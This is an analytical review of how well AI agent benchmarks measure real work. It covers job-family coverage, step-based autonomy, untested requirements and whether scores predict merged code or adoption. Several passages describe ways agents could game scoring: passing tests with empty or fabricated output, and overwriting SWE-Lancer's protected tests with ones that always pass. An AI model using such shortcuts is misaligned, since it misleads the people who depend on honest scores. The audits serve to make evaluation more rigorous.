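| Benchmark | Tasks mapped | Job families (of 23) | Skills (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| GAIA | 300 | 11 | 11 |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 7 | 23 |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| SWE-bench | 300 | 3 | 7 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 13 | 35 |

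GDPval has the widest coverage, as expected from a benchmark that starts with 44 occupations. The row for the Remote Labor Index is based on only nine public projects out of 240, so it probably understates that benchmark's range.

A job family counts as covered if a benchmark has even one task from it, so a benchmark with one contract to summarise covers legal work as fully as one with a thousand legal tasks. Each job family's share of examples is more informative, but it depends on which benchmarks the audit includes. APEX-Agents is not among the 43 audited benchmarks, and its 160 legal tasks alone would raise law's share from 0.3% to about 1%.

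To check GPT-5's labels, two people reviewed 90 randomly chosen examples. Their agreement with GPT-5 was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for skills. The appendix describes a larger check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 slightly more often. Some disagreements have no right answer, because a task such as building a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

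Agreement of around 90% is enough to show that computing dominates, but it can't confirm the smallest shares. If 0.3% of examples are legal, a random sample of 90 will probably contain none, so GPT-5 could have missed half the legal tasks without the reviewers noticing.

A benchmark's coverage of a field also doesn't show how difficult its tasks are, since entering a client's name on a form and drafting a merger agreement both count as legal work. Even a benchmark that matched US employment exactly would not represent the work people delegate, because managers may want to keep much of what they do. Wang and colleagues' map is most useful for finding kinds of work about which a benchmark can provide no evidence.

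### How many steps an agent can complete alone

Wang and colleagues also estimate how complex a task can be before agents stop succeeding. They group the actions in an agent's log into small steps, such as switching a presentation's colour theme, and count the steps to measure the task's complexity. An agent's autonomy is then

autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

where SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps and H is the success rate the user requires. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks. A user who requires 80% would give it tasks of up to four steps.

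This is a capability ceiling measured in steps, whereas METR measures in hours. Wang and colleagues avoid human working time because it depends partly on the workers' skill. They found that even in software engineering, where agents do best, success falls sharply as tasks become more complex. Outside computing, business and office work, the benchmarks contain few tasks with more than six steps, too few to locate the ceiling there.

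Measuring a task's complexity by the number of steps in agents' logs can make a hard task look simple, because an agent that gives up early leaves a short log. To test the measure, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels. The model rated the task with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

One recommendation is to divide a task that is too hard for an agent into smaller ones. That may well raise the success rate on each part, but someone then has to plan the division and check that the parts fit together. Having an agent complete ten four-step tasks is therefore different from delegating a forty-step project to it.

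### Requirements that the tests never check

A task can belong to the right occupation and still test only part of the job. To find the untested part, Hua and colleagues record four things about each task: the activity it represents, the setting in which the agent works, the product the work requires, and the part of that product that counts toward the score. Comparing the last two shows what the agent could get wrong without losing points.

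Hua and colleagues count an unchecked requirement as an evaluation gap only if the task's materials or the benchmark's own claims mention it. Otherwise, they treat it as a scope boundary, beyond which the score provides no evidence. In GDPval's grant-management task, the missing sign-off is a scope boundary, and the rubric's failure to cover every type of applicant is an evaluation gap.

OfficeQA Pro is meant to test reasoning grounded in documents, using questions about old US Treasury Bulletins. One question requires the agent to find monthly defence spending in 1940 and 1953 and adjust it for inflation. The score depends only on the final number, so an agent that remembered it from its training data would get full marks without opening a document.

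Hua and colleagues' largest audit covers all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark. In these tasks, an agent connects business and cloud services, for instance by copying records from one system to another. The auditors read the test code to see whether it compared the agent's output with the source data. The tests checked everything the source determines in 12 tasks, some of it in 10, and none of it in 3. An agent could therefore change or invent some of the content in 13 of the 25 tasks and still pass.

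One of these tasks is to archive customer-support tickets from a system called Zammad and record how long each took to resolve. The auditors wrote a script that passed all 14 tests without ever contacting Zammad. It uploads a table with column headings but no rows, then reports that it archived zero tickets.

Of the 13 tasks with gaps, 11 produce lists or tables of records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value. A checker with little time could therefore start with the tasks that produce lists or tables.

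Two of the auditors coded the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25. After the team used these tasks to clarify its definitions, a third auditor agreed with the final list on all 25. That is weaker evidence that the definitions are reliable than agreement on new tasks would be.

The audit shows that wrong work could pass, but it doesn't show how often this happened. The auditors wrote faulty scripts for two of the tasks and judged the others from the code alone. If agents usually copy the records correctly, the missing checks may hardly affect their scores. Running stricter tests on agents' existing submissions would show how often wrong work passed, and it would probably cost little because the agents would not have to repeat the tasks.

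### Passing without doing the work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) looks for such faults more systematically. It divides them into failures of task validity, where an agent can succeed without the intended ability or fail despite having it, and failures of outcome validity, where the scoring rule wrongly passes or fails the agent's work.

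Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these ideas into specific questions. For task validity, a checker asks whether the agent can access the answers and whether there is a program that solves the task, which would prove that the task is possible. For outcome validity, the questions depend on the scoring method. For instance, if answers are scored by searching for a phrase, the agent might pass by listing every possible answer. A third part covers reporting, including whether the designers publish margins of error and the effects of known flaws.

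Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. For several of the flaws, they also measured the effect on scores:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
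| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Overestimates correct programs by 31 points |
| WebArena | Scoring ignores irrelevant additions, and an AI judge accepts some empty answers | Overestimates scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release | Underestimates one agent by 28 points |

τ-bench tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline does not allow customers to change. The agent should refuse, and the scoring program checks only that the booking is unchanged. In the airline section, 38% of the tasks are like this, so an agent that returns empty responses scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o, which actually tried to help, scored 35%.

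The designers were right to include impossible requests, because knowing when to refuse is a useful ability. But an agent that solved 30% of the possible tasks and correctly refused half of the impossible requests would get about the same overall score as an idle agent, 38%. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would make the difference obvious, and so would publishing the idle agent's score next to the others.

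The SWE-Lancer flaw could have a larger effect. The tests are in a password-protected archive, and Zhu and colleagues demonstrated that an agent that doesn't know the password can still replace them with a test that always passes. Nobody has shown that any model on the leaderboard did this, so the flaw by itself is not a reason to dismiss GPT-5.2's 74.6%. A tester could check the agent's logs for changes to the archive.

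Flaws can also make a benchmark underestimate what agents can do. OSWorld's browser section used live websites, and 13 of its 46 tasks broke when those sites changed their layout or addresses.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable web applications. In one type of attack, the agent sends the database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then times the reply. The scoring program only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by including the command anywhere, even if the database never executed it. This flaw inflated results by 32.5 percentage points. In another type of attack, agents could contact a forbidden server directly when they were supposed to make the application do it. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues report a total reduction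 of 33 points, less than the sum of the two.

The checklist gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, regardless of the item's importance, so its totals are a poor guide to how much to trust a benchmark's scores. Letting an agent overwrite the tests can invalidate every result, whereas an outdated tool version may affect only a few. *MultiVerse* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark of delegated tasks, reports that the benchmark satisfies 28 of 33 applicable items, the most among six benchmarks. Its designers did the assessment themselves, and the five unmet items might matter more than the 28 it satisfies.

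Reading agents' logs can be more informative than looking at a total score. *MultiVerse* includes tasks in which the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information. When agents finished these tasks without an exchange, either the agent or the simulated user could have been at fault. *MultiVerse* reviewed a sample of 100 such attempts and found that in 99 the agent had not asked a substantive question, which is good evidence that the failures reflected the agents' behaviour.

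### Evidence for the published claims

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still have a misleading name. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews what designers claim their benchmarks measure and how they support those claims. The review began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

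Most of the papers (78.2%) define the ability they aim to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% use any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers use margins of error or statistical tests to compare models.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) present some evidence of construct validity. A designer's argument that the tasks capture what users want can count as evidence, so this standard is fairly lenient. About a third compare models with people, and 31.2% compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

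Bean and colleagues apply their eight recommendations to GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. They consider it a generally valid test of solving such problems, although models do worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that the models had seen some of the originals. Citing the score as evidence of general logical reasoning is a larger problem. The questions also require reading and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which ability the model lacked.

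The review can't show how common these weaknesses are among today's agent benchmarks. It covers conference papers published up to 2024, most of them about models that answer questions, and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as GDPval. The reviewers' judgments also varied. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

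Bean and colleagues' percentages count whether evidence exists, and its quality varies greatly. A human score on its own gives a point of comparison. Testing people who are known to differ in ability does more, because a valid test should separate them. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) does this for GAUGE, a benchmark in which agents build models to value companies. Fifty-five people did the same tasks with the same files and rules as the agents:

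| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance students | 25 | 43.2 |
| Junior analysts | 18 | 66.0 |
| Senior analysts | 12 | 88.3 |
| Best agent | – | 53.4 |

The steady rise in scores with seniority is good evidence that the tasks require something professionals learn. The agent's score of 53.4 is also easier to interpret because it falls between those of students and junior analysts. But senior analysts may also be more familiar with the expected file formats, and an agent may reach the same score as a junior analyst through very different strengths. The result doesn't show whether an employer would get as much useful work from the agent as from a person with a similar score.

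### Whether scores predict outcomes outside the benchmark

The most commonly missing check is whether agents with higher scores also do better outside the benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes ranking agents by how well their results predict performance on tasks that the benchmark left out, but acknowledges that parts of the proposal are untested. Even a successful test would show only that results on one set of test tasks predict results on another.

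*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated benchmarks for individual occupations and compared the scores with GDPval's. The rank correlation averaged 0.67, which suggests that the cheaper generated tests measure something similar to what GDPval measures.

Adoption is external to the benchmark but hard to measure. In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) collected benchmark scores and public signs of adoption, such as downloads, for 50 agents. The two had a correlation of 0.05, which they interpret as confirming that ability doesn't predict how widely people use an agent.

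The data are too weak to support that conclusion. Gao and colleagues gave every agent without a published benchmark score a default value of 0.5, and only 11 of the 50 agents had scores on SWE-bench Verified. They also gave agents without public code or downloads a zero for adoption, so OpenAI's Codex, which ranked second among those 11 on SWE-bench Verified, appears to have no users. With so many filled-in values, the correlation would probably be low even if people strongly preferred capable agents.

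In a second analysis, of 35 agents with public code, a combination of benchmark scores and the tone of online comments had a correlation of 0.52 with an agent's number of GitHub stars. Gao and colleagues don't report how much of this correlation came from the benchmark scores. People may also star a project without ever using the agent.

Comparisons across occupations show that AI use lags behind measured ability. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* found that the share of tasks on which AI could save time exceeded the share with significant Claude usage in every major occupational group. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) found a similar pattern in nine occupations. Usage figures alone can't show whether the benchmarks overestimate what agents can do or people are slow to adopt useful tools.

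Whether finished work is accepted is closer to what people who delegate care about. Programming has the best data, because GitHub records whether a project merged each proposed change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 changes written by agents. Projects merged 71.5% of them, with rates from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for Codex.

Comparing these rates with benchmark scores can mislead because people use different agents for different work. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes and 55% of changes meant to improve performance. The merge rates of two equally good agents could therefore differ by up to 29 percentage points if developers used one for documentation and the other for performance. Merging also depends on who proposes the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 changes in which the contributor's earlier contact with the project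 mattered more than whether the change included tests. It also cites a finding that merging is a poor indicator of later code quality.

METR's blind review of repairs avoids most of these problems because the maintainers judged different models' work on the same issues. It shows that test scores overestimate how often maintainers would accept a repair, but five models are too few to establish how well the scores predict acceptance. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) also connects the result to an experiment from early 2025, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers' low acceptance rate makes the slowdown a little less surprising.

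The most direct test so far is *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). It examined five model upgrades in Claude Code and a 19-day suspension of Fable 5, when developers lost access for reasons unrelated to their work. The estimated effect on the share of changes merged within seven days was an increase of 1.4 percentage points from access to Fable 5 and a decrease of 0.9 points from upgrades, but neither was statistically significant. The newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on coding benchmarks, but given the margin of error, the upgrades are unlikely to have raised the merge rate by more than about 0.2 points.

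This is strong evidence that benchmark gains do not translate directly into higher merge rates, but weaker evidence that better models were no more useful, because developers can respond to a better model by giving it harder work. Suppose they submit 100 easy changes with the old model and projects merge 80. With the new model, they submit 100 easy changes and 50 harder ones, and projects merge 90 of the easy changes and 30 of the harder ones. The merge rate is still 80% (120 out of 150), but the number of merged changes has risen by half. The share of changes that failed automated checks was also flat, which would fit the same explanation.

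A better test would compare agents on the same pool of work. An organisation could randomly assign its incoming requests to agents with different benchmark scores, and the people who made the requests could decide whether to use each result without knowing which agent produced it. Including many agents would help, because a benchmark with no predictive value would still rank three agents in the right order one time in six, but six agents only one time in 720.

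*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tests experimentally whether people in consulting, data analysis and management produce more when they use more capable models. Because the results are about people working with AI, they could support using a benchmark to predict how well people work with a model, but they would not show that people could hand over the whole task.

### One upload task, checked four ways

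One of APEX-SWE's public tasks is small enough to follow through the whole sequence. The agent has to write a Python script that uploads a file called users.csv to a folder labelled with the date. The folder is in LocalStack, a program that imitates Amazon's cloud storage on an ordinary computer.

The first step is to classify the task by type of work. Hua and colleagues classify it as carrying out a procedure and keeping records, activities that occur in many occupations. Since the agent does them by programming, the task would almost certainly count as computing in Wang and colleagues' map. Adding it to a collection of benchmarks would therefore not improve coverage of the neglected job families.

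The next step is to compare what the task requires with what the tests check. The agent starts with the file, the login details and a running storage service. It must produce a working script and a stored copy whose rows match the original. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file in the right format appears in the right place, but none compares the rows. Because the instructions explicitly say to upload users.csv, the missing row check is an evaluation gap. Putting the script into regular use is outside the task, so not testing it is only a scope boundary.

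To answer the checklist's questions about tasks and scoring, the auditors ran four scripts. The official solution passed, so the task is possible. But three faulty scripts also passed all six tests. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. After a single comparison with users.csv was added, all three failed and the official solution still passed.

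The benchmark's scoring program also does not count a test as a failure if a service error causes the test to be skipped, so an outage could help a bad script pass this task. Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation when a service fails.

The last step is to limit the claim to what the evidence supports. A pass shows that the agent's script can put a plausible file in the right place, but not that the agent copied the data. Even if the tests were perfect, one task couldn't establish that the agent can handle cloud storage in general. To find out whether people could delegate such work, a company could have agents write upload scripts for its own files, then restore the stored copies and compare them with the originals. If agents with higher APEX-SWE scores produced more matching copies, the benchmark would have predicted a result that customers need.
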